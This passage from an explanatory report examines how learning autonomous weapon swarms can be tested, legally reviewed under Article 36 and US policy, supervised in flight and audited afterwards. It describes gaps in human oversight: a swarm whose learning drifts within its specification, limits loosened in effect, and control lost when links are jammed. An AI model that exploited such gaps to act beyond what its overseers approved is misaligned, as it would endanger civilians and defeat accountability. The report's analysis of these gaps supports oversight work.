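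The researchers and the testing office also held a two-day workshop on digital test plans, which can link each mission requirement to the tests and decisions that depend on it. After an update changes a weapon, these links could help testers find which tests to repeat, but they would not show whether a test is still adequate. The project continued into another year, and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center published *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* in September 2024.

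Schmidt and Guertin, who have both headed the operational testing office, wrote in April 2026 that the Pentagon could field software faster than it could objectively assess it. They cite drone prototypes that went from concept to contract in as little as 110 days, compared with 12 to 18 months under older processes. They recommend more automated testing and realistic simulation, with independent oversight, but write that simulation cannot yet replace live trials.

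Continued testing would require people and equipment for longer. The guidebook says a programme might normally shrink or close its test team once a system is in service, but a machine-learning system needs the team to continue. It also says the extra testing is likely to raise costs and lengthen schedules.

### The case for sampling learning histories

Testers can find a dangerous learning history without trying every possible one. They can choose histories that seem likely to cause dangerous behavior, just as crash testers stage collisions rather than ordinary journeys.

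An example with invented numbers shows how much it helps to include ambushes in tests. Suppose 1% of missions involve an ambush. The swarm fails in 1 in 50 of these missions because of what it learns, and in 1 in 10,000 of the others. The overall failure rate is about 3 in 10,000, and about two-thirds of the failures occur in missions with an ambush. If testers fly 300 missions with ambushes at the usual 1% rate, they have about a 9% chance of seeing any failure. If they include an ambush in all 300, the chance rises to 99.8%.

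The testers in this example already suspect that ambushes matter. When testers have no such clue, software can search for dangerous histories by using the result of each test to choose the next. The guidebook reports that several tools can do this, but all of them need an approved simulation to search in. A search that finds no dangerous history doesn't prove that none exists.

Results in Jiang's swarm simulation differed widely between random seeds, which a single run would have hidden. This is some evidence for sampling several learning runs. The differences arose in training before deployment, but learning in flight could vary for similar reasons.

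### Testing the learning process

Testers can also examine the rule that turns experience into updates. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check whether it does. They can do this without knowing the correct output. For example, replacing a word with a synonym should not change the output of a program that analyses text.

Such a test of the tally could catch a serious error with one ambush. Testers would have one survivor report the six lost units, then have all six survivors report the same losses. The estimate should be the same both times. Software that simply adds up the reports would give 0.50 in the first case and 0.83 in the second. This comparison reveals a flaw that could affect a vast number of histories, without testers having to fly any of them.

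Another test could measure how far one event can move the estimate. For the tally, a developer can prove that six new labels never raise an estimate of 2/10 above 8/16. Engineers call such proofs about software "formal methods", and according to the guidebook, they can in some cases limit a trained model's worst errors. But Figueiredo and colleagues point out that the mathematical model must describe the autonomous behaviour completely and that testers need full access to it. Companies often treat their software as a trade secret, and Porter and colleagues report that this has already made several otherwise understandable systems black boxes for testers.

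Testing the learning process can also reveal a faulty reward. Jiang found one during development when every policy learned to stay away from the objective. However, methods for testing learning are less mature than those for testing a finished model. In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that ways to measure a system's ability to learn still needed research. The 2025 guidebook left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions.

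### Testing after fielding

Field tests can supply the real terrain, real radio conditions and actual enemy that simulations lack. The guidebook recommends introducing a system in phases, measuring its performance continuously and setting limits in advance that trigger intervention. For a swarm, one such limit might cap the share of harmless silences that it treats as attacks.

Porter and colleagues compare introducing a system gradually to training a doctor. A hospital lets a new doctor perform simple procedures under supervision before allowing riskier ones. A military could field a system with only its least dangerous function, such as searching, while the software records what it would have done with more freedom. Supervisors would extend its permissions as the record improved. Scaleout's shadow mode applies a similar idea to image models that change between missions.

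A record of what shadow software would have done while another policy flew the aircraft is good evidence about individual decisions but weaker evidence about long sequences of them. If the shadow software would have turned away from a valley that the aircraft flew through, the record shows that choice but not what would have happened next. The shadow software also learns from events that the other policy encountered, which may differ from those it would have met in control.

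The speed of updates also constrains testing. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, said at CNAS that updates may come within hours or days during a war. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he suggested putting trained testers in combat units so that updates would not always have to go back to a central facility. That might work for models that technicians retrain on the ground between flights.

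A model that updates in the air may change faster than even these testers can test it. If a swarm updates every ten minutes and a set of tests takes two hours, the results arrive twelve versions late. The swarm could wait to use each new version until the tests finish, but its model would be two hours out of date, and it would need a working link to receive the approval.

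## Certification and legal review of a weapon that changes

A weapon that learns may be running different software by the time engineers finish testing it or lawyers finish reviewing it. Certification is an authority's formal statement that a system meets set requirements, while a legal review assesses whether a state can use a weapon lawfully. Both rest on evidence about the version examined, so states have to decide which later changes require a new certification or review.

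### Article 36 and modified weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts one, it must determine whether the protocol, or any other rule of international law that applies to the state, would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

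The treaty sets no review procedure, so each state designs its own. Only a handful of states are publicly known to carry out reviews. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but it was reviewing weapons before the treaty existed. Some scholars conclude that the duty to review weapons has not become customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty.

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and a swarm that has learned something since its review may count as one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, interprets the duty to review as covering existing weapons whose function has been altered and weapons modified after passing a review. States that conduct reviews generally agree, if the modification could matter legally. They presumably had changes made by engineers in mind, but the article makes no distinction based on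 who or what makes the change. On this reading, the swarm that learned to link silence with attack may have needed another review within half an hour of takeoff.

Autonomy also widens the review. A lawyer who reviews a rifle asks whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether a soldier can aim it at a lawful target. The soldier chooses the target. When a swarm helps choose targets, reviewers must also consider whether its users can still distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

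It is unclear how well a machine must perform these tasks. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker had a "reasonable belief" that the target was lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Some lawyers want a machine to do at least as well as a trained human operator. Whichever standard a state adopts, a learning swarm must still meet it after every update.

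### Reviewing what a weapon could learn

Read literally, Article 36 requires the whole review before the weapon goes into use. Reviewers of a learning swarm would have to anticipate the events it might meet, work out how its software would change in response, and judge whether every resulting behaviour was lawful. Even twenty losses of contact can produce about a million possible learning histories, and an opponent would choose some of the events the swarm meets. Legal writers who have studied in situ learning conclude that such a review may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained systems.

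Many lawyers favour further reviews after deployment, when they can examine what the weapon has learned. But Article 36 is meant to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and a later review may come too late for that. A swarm could learn a dangerous response and act on it before anyone reviewed the change.

A series of reviews could still satisfy the article, but only if each review covered the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next one. The weapon would then never use a behaviour that nobody had assessed.

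The tally from the earlier examples shows how short the interval between reviews might have to be. Suppose reviewers have approved the swarm's behaviour only while the estimate is below 0.5. If the record is two attacks in ten losses, six more losses labelled as attacks bring the estimate to 0.5. The next review has to happen before the sixth, whether that comes in a month or in ten minutes. An ambush that silences six units at once leaves no time for a review. A swarm with a record of 200 attacks in 1,000 losses could add 599 more losses labelled as attacks before it needed one.

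Fixed review dates are a poor fit for a learning weapon. A limit on the number of events would work better, but only the software on board the weapon can count them, and it would have to stop learning when it reached the limit.

Reviewers could also approve more behaviour in advance. If stopping and carrying on are both lawful wherever the swarm may fly, the choice between them raises no new legal question, whichever of the million histories occurred. This is realistic for a policy that can only choose between a few responses, but much harder for one that can choose any route, because a manoeuvre may be harmless over forest and dangerous over a village. Either way, the approach works only if limits on what the software can learn keep its behaviour within what lawyers have examined.

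### Which changes need a fresh review

If every small update required a new review, no weapon could lawfully learn during a mission. The legal writers therefore separate optimisation from changes that go further. Optimisation improves how a weapon pursues a fixed goal without raising the risk of unlawful behaviour, and strictly speaking it needs no new review. In their example, a weapon that locates and shoots targets learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. The same weapon must not learn to attack closer to civilians than its reviewers expected, even if that would destroy more targets. Learning that changes the type of risk to civilians, or increases that risk, requires a new review.

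When a swarm learns to treat lost contact with a unit as a sign of attack, its goal stays the same, so the decision whether to repeat the legal review has to depend on how much legal risk the new behavior adds. Changing radio frequency after losing contact adds little or no risk. The risk of flying around the place where contact ended depends on what lies under the new route. If a unit transmits less, its operators can no longer confirm that it has received an order to call off the attack, which weakens one of their precautions. If it ranks nearby vehicles higher as targets, the weapon needs a new review.

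Someone has to make these judgements before the unit acts on what it has learned. Deciding that a detour adds no legal risk requires knowing the terrain, who lives there and how often the swarm will fly it, which is much of what a full review would examine. Reviewers can use the line to decide where to concentrate, but they will often still have to do the work.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose a swarm spends 5% of its flying time over inhabited ground when reviewers approve it, and each update adds one percentage point. After ten updates the figure has tripled to 15%, though no single update looked serious. To catch this, reviewers would have to compare each version with the one they approved rather than with the previous one.

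Some dangerous changes may also fall outside a legal review. A swarm whose new route brings it towards its own troops from an unexpected direction may get those troops killed, but the law of armed conflict mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, and is not designed to protect an army from its own accidents. A swarm that abandons its search whenever communications go silent may be lawful even if it is useless. Test officials and commanders would have to catch both problems.

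William Boothby, a lawyer who writes on weapons reviews, made a related distinction in 2018. He would accept software that learns to recognise civilians and other protected people more reliably, but reject software that lets a weapon loosen limits that people set in advance to reflect targeting law. For cases in between, he wants tests to determine exactly how the learning is limited and whether every possible outcome complies with the law. However, testers can cover every outcome only for simple learning rules.

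A weapon that learns can also loosen a limit in effect without changing the stated number. In an invented example, a swarm may attack a vehicle only if the estimated probability that it is hostile is at least 0.9. From its camera alone, one unit estimates a probability of 0.8 that a parked van is hostile, or odds of 4 to 1. Another unit nearby then goes silent. The software has learned that such a silence is three times as likely if the van is hostile as if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by three. The odds rise to 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or about 0.92, and the unit may attack.

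If a ridge caused the silence, and would have done so whoever owned the van, the correct multiplier was one and the probability should have stayed at 0.8. Nobody changed the limit of 0.9, but the swarm now attacks on weaker evidence than the reviewers assumed. Boothby's distinction is sound, but reviewers who apply it need to check the inputs to the calculation as well as the limit.

### Verification during operation

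The legal scholars Vestner and Rossi argued in 2021 for checking a learning weapon while it operates. An authority would first certify it for a limited set of scenarios and acknowledge that the tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor its performance continuously and report to regulators, who could re-evaluate the weapon and order corrections.

Vestner and Rossi see two advantages in checking a weapon system while it is running. The checks take place in real operating conditions, so they can detect violations that no test anticipated. They also help commanders keep control, and Vestner and Rossi doubt that any commander would give critical functions to a system they could not control.

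Checks during operation suit learning software better than a single review does, and they may be the only way to find out what a swarm has learned in terrain that nobody simulated. But these checks compare behaviour with a specification, and a swarm that treats silence as a sign of attack may stay within its specification. If the rules set a search area and a list of permitted targets, a unit can react to every harmless silence without breaking either. Continuous reports also help an operator fix a navigation fault, but some violations, such as a wrongful killing, cannot be corrected afterwards.

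The reports also need a radio link. In the scenario, the swarm changes most when units stop responding, and its reports may not get through at that point. Regulators could require the swarm to stop learning when it cannot report, but it would then lose the adaptation its designers wanted most.

#### A different weapon in every unit

A conventional review examines a type of weapon and assumes that every copy behaves alike. That assumption fails if each unit learns from its own experience. Fifty swarms of twelve units, with every unit learning separately, could produce 600 versions in a day. Reviewers would need access to the units in a combat zone and specialists who understand the software.

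Inspecting a sample of units saves less work than it seems to. If one unit in a swarm of twelve has learned a harmful response, reviewers who pick three at random have a 25% chance of including it. They would do better to start with the units that had the most unusual experiences, such as the survivor of an ambush, though the unit with the most unusual history may not return for inspection.

Sharing updates reduces the number of versions to review. A swarm that averages its units' models has only one, until a broken communication link splits the swarm into groups that update separately.

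Researchers have also worked on weapons that would report their learning, so that users could tell when a new legal review might be needed. This could spare reviewers from inspecting hundreds of units that had barely changed. People would still have to decide in advance what the software should report, and a system designed to detect large parameter changes could miss a small one that pushed an estimate over a threshold.

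### Approval and retesting under US policy

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It also requires new tests when a system's operating state changes, for example because of machine learning. The tests must show that the system has kept its safety features and still operates as intended.

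These requirements account for learning that undoes an earlier approval, but they do not specify how large the change must be. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, criticise the directive for not defining a "substantial" model update that would require revalidation. The directive also does not specify how often officials should re-evaluate models that engineers retrain or that keep learning. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that critics, including some in the defence industry, fear that AI weapons may enter service without rigorous review.

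If every update counts as a change, a swarm that learns in flight has to pass new tests before it uses what it has learned. The tests may take much longer than the time between updates, so the policy could in practice forbid such learning. If only substantial updates count, someone has to decide which ones are substantial. In the first section's example, raising a parameter from 0.3 to 0.6 cut the number of silences needed to stop a search from four to two. An engineer might call that a minor adjustment, but a commander who relied on the search would probably disagree.

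British guidance from 2024 is more specific, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. It proposes certification, third-party audits and a list of decisions that nobody may delegate to a machine. But it is not binding and does not resolve how to validate a model that adapts.

### A comparison with medical software

Regulators of medical devices face a similar problem, because a program that reads scans can improve as it sees more patients. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some future changes together with the device. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with a description of the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the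 plan may require one.

The plan resembles the legal writers' series of reviews, since the authority approves a range of future versions and the product has to stay within that range. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA also asks whether a change will be the same on every device or differ between devices, for instance to suit one hospital's patients. Devices that change differently are comparable to a swarm whose units learn different things.

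A comparable plan for a swarm might let learning move the estimated probability of attack between 0.1 and 0.4. If units stop searching only when the estimate reaches 0.5, no update within the plan could make them stop after a single silence. A change to 0.45 would require a new decision, even if the developers thought it harmless.

The medical plan works partly because a manufacturer can test a new version before patients depend on it. Doctors often learn later whether a scan showed a tumour, so the tests can use reliable labels. A swarm that updates in flight has little time to test, and may never learn why a unit went silent. An opponent might also change its appearance to exploit a weakness in the software, which tumours don't do. The comparison is therefore most useful for weapons whose models change between missions. For learning during a mission, reviewers could borrow the idea of an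 approved range, but they would need other evidence to set one.

### The 2026 convention text

Governments have also discussed self-modifying weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would have barred a system from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention. A separate passage said that states should conduct a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or that significantly changes its anticipated effects. A swarm that took a new route after a silence might leave its targeting software untouched, but if the route brought armed aircraft over a village, the change would still fall under this passage because of its anticipated effects.

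The passage used "should" and began by describing its measures as additional to states' legal obligations. In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for that opening phrase to be removed because it wanted the whole text turned into a binding treaty (Stop Killer Robots, *Box IV*, 2026).

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out two strongly worded provisions on predictability in a draft from July 2026. One prohibited the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. The other required the weapon's operation to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC also wanted to keep a duty to test weapons in realistic and variable environments. A swarm that behaves differently after an ambush could have trouble meeting each of these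 requirements.

The ICRC thought the draft was too weak in other respects. It wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. To explain the restriction, it gave the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. The restriction would also limit how a swarm could act on a wrong inference, since a van parked near a drone that has gone silent is not military by nature.

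The negotiators had as much trouble with degrees of change as the Pentagon. Belgium and other countries raised concerns about the word "substantial" during the talks, according to an automatic United Nations transcript titled *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The chair's revised draft of 3 September used "material" instead. In the transcript, the chair explains that terms like "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is familiar to lawyers, but it doesn't define how many extra silences a swarm may react to before the change becomes material.

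The chair also tried to save the disputed provision on predictability and explainability. Some delegations objected that these were not agreed terms in the law of armed conflict and had no shared interpretation, so the new draft explained what each required. Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis and warned against weakening it further. The United States said its main remaining concern was whether the text stated the law accurately.

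Further cuts followed before the group adopted the text by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to design and development, and to ethical considerations. It also reports that the final version covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, blames states including Russia and the United States. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

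The adopted text still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. It is less clear what the text allows a learning swarm to do. Neither Human Rights Watch nor Reuters mentions machine learning in its account of the final version, so the December wording on real-time learning may not reflect what states agreed.

The text may leave a lot of room for autonomous functions. Hours before its adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that paragraph 36(d) did not preclude such functions "within mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including self-protection and navigation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A swarm's response to silence would probably count as both. If a commander had authorised the search area and the types of target, a unit that learned to avoid valleys or stop transmitting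 after a loss could remain within those parameters, however much its behaviour had changed.

The delegate also listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those where "should" in the December draft had become "must". But Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, understood "must" to reflect only the obligations a state already has, so the stronger wording would add little for a state in its position. Türkiye added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which outside reviewers of a learning weapon might well want to see.

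The text then went to the convention's review conference in Geneva. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. But the conference works by consensus, and Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference agreed on 21 November to "develop" an instrument over two years.

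Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) adds that the expert group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, and may recommend a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. If states do so, they will have to decide whether the prohibition also covers weapons whose behavior is predictable now but may become unpredictable as they learn.

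### Oversight based on behaviour

Simmons-Edler and colleagues think arguments over labels such as "fully autonomous" have delayed regulation. One influential definition covers only systems that expand their abilities beyond human expectations without human intervention, which excludes most weapons now in use or close to deployment. Critics consider the usual American definition too broad because it could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

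They propose closer oversight for any military system that meets two criteria:

- It needs machine learning or similar AI methods to function, and these bring specific risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably, changing after deployment or failing in unfamiliar surroundings.
- At least one capability that depends on those methods contributes to decisions or advice on the use of lethal force, with some autonomy. Human supervision does not exempt the system.

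A weapon swarm with a learned image detector meets both criteria even before it learns anything about silence, because the detector helps to choose its targets. A swarm that finds targets by fixed rules and uses learning only to steer is a harder case. The second criterion arguably covers the steering policy too, because the route determines which targets the camera can find, although the developers could argue that the learned part has nothing to do with lethal force.

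The criteria have an advantage over a test based on goals because they can still apply to a swarm that keeps its original mission. But they identify which systems need closer oversight, not when an approved system needs another review. A swarm that learned to treat silence as attack would meet them just as it did before. For changes after deployment, Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely on other measures, including continued monitoring, audits of failures and stress tests in unfamiliar conditions. They give more weight to performance in realistic conditions than to explanations of how a model works, since researchers have no standard way to interpret complex models.

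One proposal would leave the detailed standards to a voluntary international consortium, which could revise them as weapons changed. Governments would test their own weapons with their own staff and would not have to disclose sensitive details. This might attract states that reject a treaty, and a standing body could decide what counts as a substantial update more quickly than a review conference that has to reach consensus. But a government could stay out, or join and keep an unfavourable result secret. Outsiders would learn little about a particular swarm from the standards unless its owner agreed to an external audit.

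## Supervision during the mission and audit after it

A swarm may learn from losing contact with some of its units, but the same loss can prevent people from supervising that learning and destroy the records needed to audit it. When an enemy jams the radios, the software can learn from the lost contact, but the operator can't see what it has learned. Shooting down a unit often destroys its recordings too. Investigators may later find that they have the fewest records from the minutes they most need to understand.

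### Control before launch and in flight

Before launch, people can limit where the swarm may attack, for how long, and which types of target it may strike. They also choose the fallback rule and the version of the model that each unit starts with. Each unit carries these settings, so they still apply without a radio link, but they rely on equipment that can fail. An area limit works only if the unit knows where it is, and an enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the radios. A limit on target types depends on the image model distinguishing a troop carrier from a bus. A time limit is the most dependable of the three because it needs only a working clock, but it doesn't prevent mistakes made before the time runs out.

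While the swarm is in flight, an operator with a link to it can shrink its operating area, remove a target type, call off an attack or recall the swarm. If the units store old versions of the model, the operator could also restore one. But an order has to reach every unit. If each of twelve units independently has a 90% chance of receiving a recall order, the chance that all twelve receive it is 0.9¹², or about 28%. Sending the order three times raises this to about 99% if the attempts are independent, but they are not if something like a ridge blocks a unit's radio during all three.

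After contact ends, only the settings on board still limit what the swarm does. How much this matters depends on the person's role before the link broke. A drone that needs a person to start each attack can't attack without the link, but one that a person only monitors can still attack with no one watching. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in what it calls current practice a human initiates them. A Pentagon official responded to the report by saying that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

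### Returning, waiting, ending the mission or continuing

A fallback rule has to work without knowing why contact ended, and each of the usual choices is wrong for some causes.

An aircraft that returns to a set point brings its recordings home, but a jammer can force it to return. It is still armed on the way back and may be unable to identify itself to its own side's air defences. If jamming also affects its navigation, it may not find its way back.

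When units lose contact with the operator, waiting for it to return works well if the break is short. As an invented example, out of 100 breaks, 70 end within two minutes, 20 more end within twenty minutes, and 10 never end. If the units wait two minutes, 70 missions are saved. Waiting twenty minutes saves another 20, but the units use battery power circling for up to eighteen more minutes over whatever is below them. A unit that waits too long may run out of power and come down in an unplanned place.

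Ending the mission by landing or deliberately crashing the drones stops further attacks soonest. But it can leave explosives on the ground where a child might find them, and an opponent may recover the software. Timing also matters, because a drone that breaks off an attack a second before impact may hit the house next to its target.

If the swarm continues its mission after losing contact, jamming alone does not stop it, but the operator's information goes out of date. Suppose an area is empty of civilians when the operator loses contact, and there is a 5% chance every ten minutes that some arrive. After an hour, the chance that civilians have arrived is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The operator might learn of their arrival from another source but have no way to tell the swarm. If the swarm learns online, its policy may also have changed by then.

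Designers can combine these choices, for example by having a unit wait two minutes and then return. This is still a fixed rule, but in a swarm, fallback rules can interact with learning. If three units lose their operator and fly home, they soon pass out of radio range of the other nine, which then record three losses of contact. Software that labels every missing unit as attacked will learn from these departures as if they were attacks, even though the safety rule worked as intended. The departing units could announce that they are leaving, unless their transmitters are broken.

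### The American provision on lost communications

The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 required designers to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" a weapon would not autonomously select and engage targets that had not been "previously selected by an authorized human operator". A drone that lost its link could finish an attack on a tank its operator had chosen, but it could not choose another tank.

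The sentence covered only semi-autonomous weapons carried by, or integrated with, uncrewed platforms. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The rule was therefore not a general ban on autonomous attacks after loss of contact, and it would not have covered a swarm designed to select its own targets.

The rule does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. Its omission may have changed little, and Garamone, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an official news item, described the core of the directive as unchanged. Under the 2023 text, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if its makers do not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its link fails would therefore be an autonomous weapon, and would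 generally need approval from senior officials. But this definition depends on the makers' intent, whereas the old rule restricted what a weapon could be designed to do when communications failed. The difference could matter for a weapon that can choose targets but is not supposed to. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, reports that some weapons capable of fully autonomous operation count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy.

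The 2023 directive still treats loss of contact as a hazard. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that its list of possible causes of failure again includes degraded communications and jamming, and that designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Human Rights Watch adds that this requirement does not mean never engaging targets.

A more general provision also covers autonomous weapons. It requires them to complete engagements within a time, an area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator; without a link, it must end the engagement. But the provision does not require a weapon to stop merely because it has lost contact. If the swarm that treats silence as a sign of attack stayed inside its area and finished on time, the provision would not clearly require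 it to stop.

The directive also has a category of "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which let an operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Some are exempt from senior review, including those that attack only equipment and defend other uncrewed vehicles. A swarm could fall into that category. The label depends on the weapon's design, so it would still apply while the operator was cut off from the swarm.

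These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the department did not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Losing contact can remove both abilities at once.

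### How many units one person can supervise

Even with a working link, one person can't follow every unit in a large swarm. Twelve units that each send one message a second produce 720 messages a minute. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe direct control of individual robots in a swarm as "both impossible and counterproductive" and conclude that human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. The operator gives an order such as "search this valley", and algorithms decide which unit goes where.

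In 2020, researchers found a shortage of studies on how people can command swarms effectively. In both the combat use of Swarmer's drones in Ukraine and the live-fire test in Florida, one operator commanded three drones. That ratio doesn't show how well the operators understood what the drones were doing or whether they would have noticed a change in the drones' behaviour.

Researchers who study human control of robots often estimate an operator's capacity from how long a robot can work acceptably without attention and how long the operator must spend on it each time it needs attention.

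number of robots = 1 + (time without attention / time needing attention)

Suppose, using invented times, that each unit in a swarm of twelve can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention. One person can supervise 1 + 60/10 = 7 units, so the swarm needs two people. If each unit needs 20 seconds of attention after every 20 seconds alone following an ambush, one person can supervise only 1 + 20/20 = 2 units, and the same twelve units need six people. The formula works only if units need help at different times, but an ambush may make them all need it at once.

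Supervising the swarm as a group reduces this workload but can hide differences between units. A display might show that the swarm has searched 80% of the valley but not that one unit now turns back at every silence. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also write that there seems to be no general method for explaining how the rules of individual robots produce the behaviour of the group. An operator who sees the swarm spread out may therefore be unable to tell whether the cause is a fixed rule, an ordinary obstacle or a recent update.

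Slow changes are even harder to notice. In the earlier testing example, twenty trials were barely enough to detect a change in how often a unit reacts, and an operator may see fewer than twenty silences in a whole mission. For a simple design, the display could show the estimated probability of attack and its threshold, so the operator could see that the estimate had risen from 0.35 to 0.45, but a neural network may contain no such number to display.

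Ekelhof and Persi Paoli do not think that interaction between machines inevitably rules out human control. Commanders control soldiers without directing their every step. But a commander can ask a sergeant why the platoon left the road, while a swarm's operator can get only the information its designers arranged for it to provide.

### What an investigator needs

Suppose a unit attacks a farmer's van shortly after a neighbouring unit goes silent. To find out why, an investigator needs five kinds of record:

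- **The model version.** The unit may not have been running the version that engineers have on the ground, so the investigator needs its exact parameters at the moment of the attack.
- **The sensor inputs.** These include camera images, the unit's position and the messages it received. The log also has to note when an expected message failed to arrive, because a log of received messages alone contains no entry for a silence.
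- **The updates.** The investigator needs to know what each update changed, which unit sent it and which events it came from.
- **The resulting action.** What the policy commanded may differ from what the aircraft did, for instance because of wind or a damaged motor.
- **The approvals.** These identify who approved the starting version, the mission limits, the use of online learning and, if a person had to agree to it, the attack itself.

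The 2023 US directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, to a degree appropriate to the possible consequences. It does not list the records a weapon must keep, and it leaves the Pentagon's operational testing office to set standards for collecting data after fielding.

### Gaps in the evidence

The records of a destroyed unit may survive only if it had already sent them to another unit or to the ground, and a jammer can block transmission for several minutes before the unit is lost. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct part of the missing records. In the earlier case of ten units, the merged estimate was 0.48, based on 150 examples. If the ambushed unit is destroyed, the other nine still have records of 90 examples with an average of 0.2. The missing unit must have contributed 150 × 0.48 − 90 × 0.2 = 54 from its 60 examples, so its estimate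 was 54/60 = 0.9.

This subtraction recovers the lost unit's estimate but not the events behind it, so the investigator still does not know whether the 60 examples came from one ambush or many. If two units are lost, it gives only their combined contribution.

Clock errors can also make the order of events uncertain. One unit's log may show that it sent an update at 14:03:10, while another's shows that it attacked the van at 14:03:09. If the clocks could differ by two seconds, the investigator cannot tell whether the update came before the attack. Units often correct their clocks using satellite signals, which an enemy may be jamming. Numbering the messages helps, because if the attacking unit's log records update 57 and then the attack, the order is clear whatever the clocks showed. But numbering cannot establish the order of two events on units that exchanged no messages.

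Units may also have been running different versions, especially if the swarm had split into groups. A version recovered from a surviving unit may behave differently from the one running on the unit that attacked the van, and the investigator might not know.

If all the records survive, engineers can replay the event. They load the exact model, give it the recorded inputs and check that it commands the same attack. They then remove the neighbour's silence from the inputs and run the model again. If it no longer commands the attack, the silence affected the decision. They can also repeat the training without the earlier ambush to test whether the model's response to silence came from it.

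Such a test has limits. If either the silence or a shadow on the van would have been enough to trigger the attack, removing one at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Without the silence, the other units in the real swarm would also have moved differently, which would have changed other inputs. Even a perfect replay from a complete input log would not show why the neighbour went silent if the software never received that information.

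### The storage problem

Saving every version of a model takes little storage, but sending the versions to safety by radio is slow. A model with 10 million parameters at 2 bytes each takes up 20 megabytes. If 50 units each save 20 versions, the 1,000 files total 20 gigabytes, which would fit on an ordinary memory card. But each version is 160 million bits, so sending just one over a link that carries 100,000 bits a second takes about 27 minutes.

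If each unit makes a new version every ten minutes, the 20 versions cover a mission of 200 minutes. In that time the link could carry seven of the 1,000 versions in full, if the whole swarm shares it and sends nothing else. Sending all of them would take about eighteen and a half days. Nearly all the versions therefore exist only on the units that made them until those units return.

The sensor inputs take up more space than the models. A video stream of 5 million bits a second fills 2.25 GB an hour, as much as 112 versions of the model. Fifty units would produce about 112 GB of video an hour, which they could store on board but not send over the same link. Keeping only the seconds around each attack would save most of the space, but would lose the earlier silences from which the unit learned how to respond.

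A much smaller record is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing any part of the file almost certainly gives a different code. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes, so the hashes of all 1,000 versions take 32 kilobytes. The link could carry them in under three seconds. If investigators find a model on a damaged unit, they can check its hash against the one sent during the flight. Matching hashes also show that two units were running the same version.

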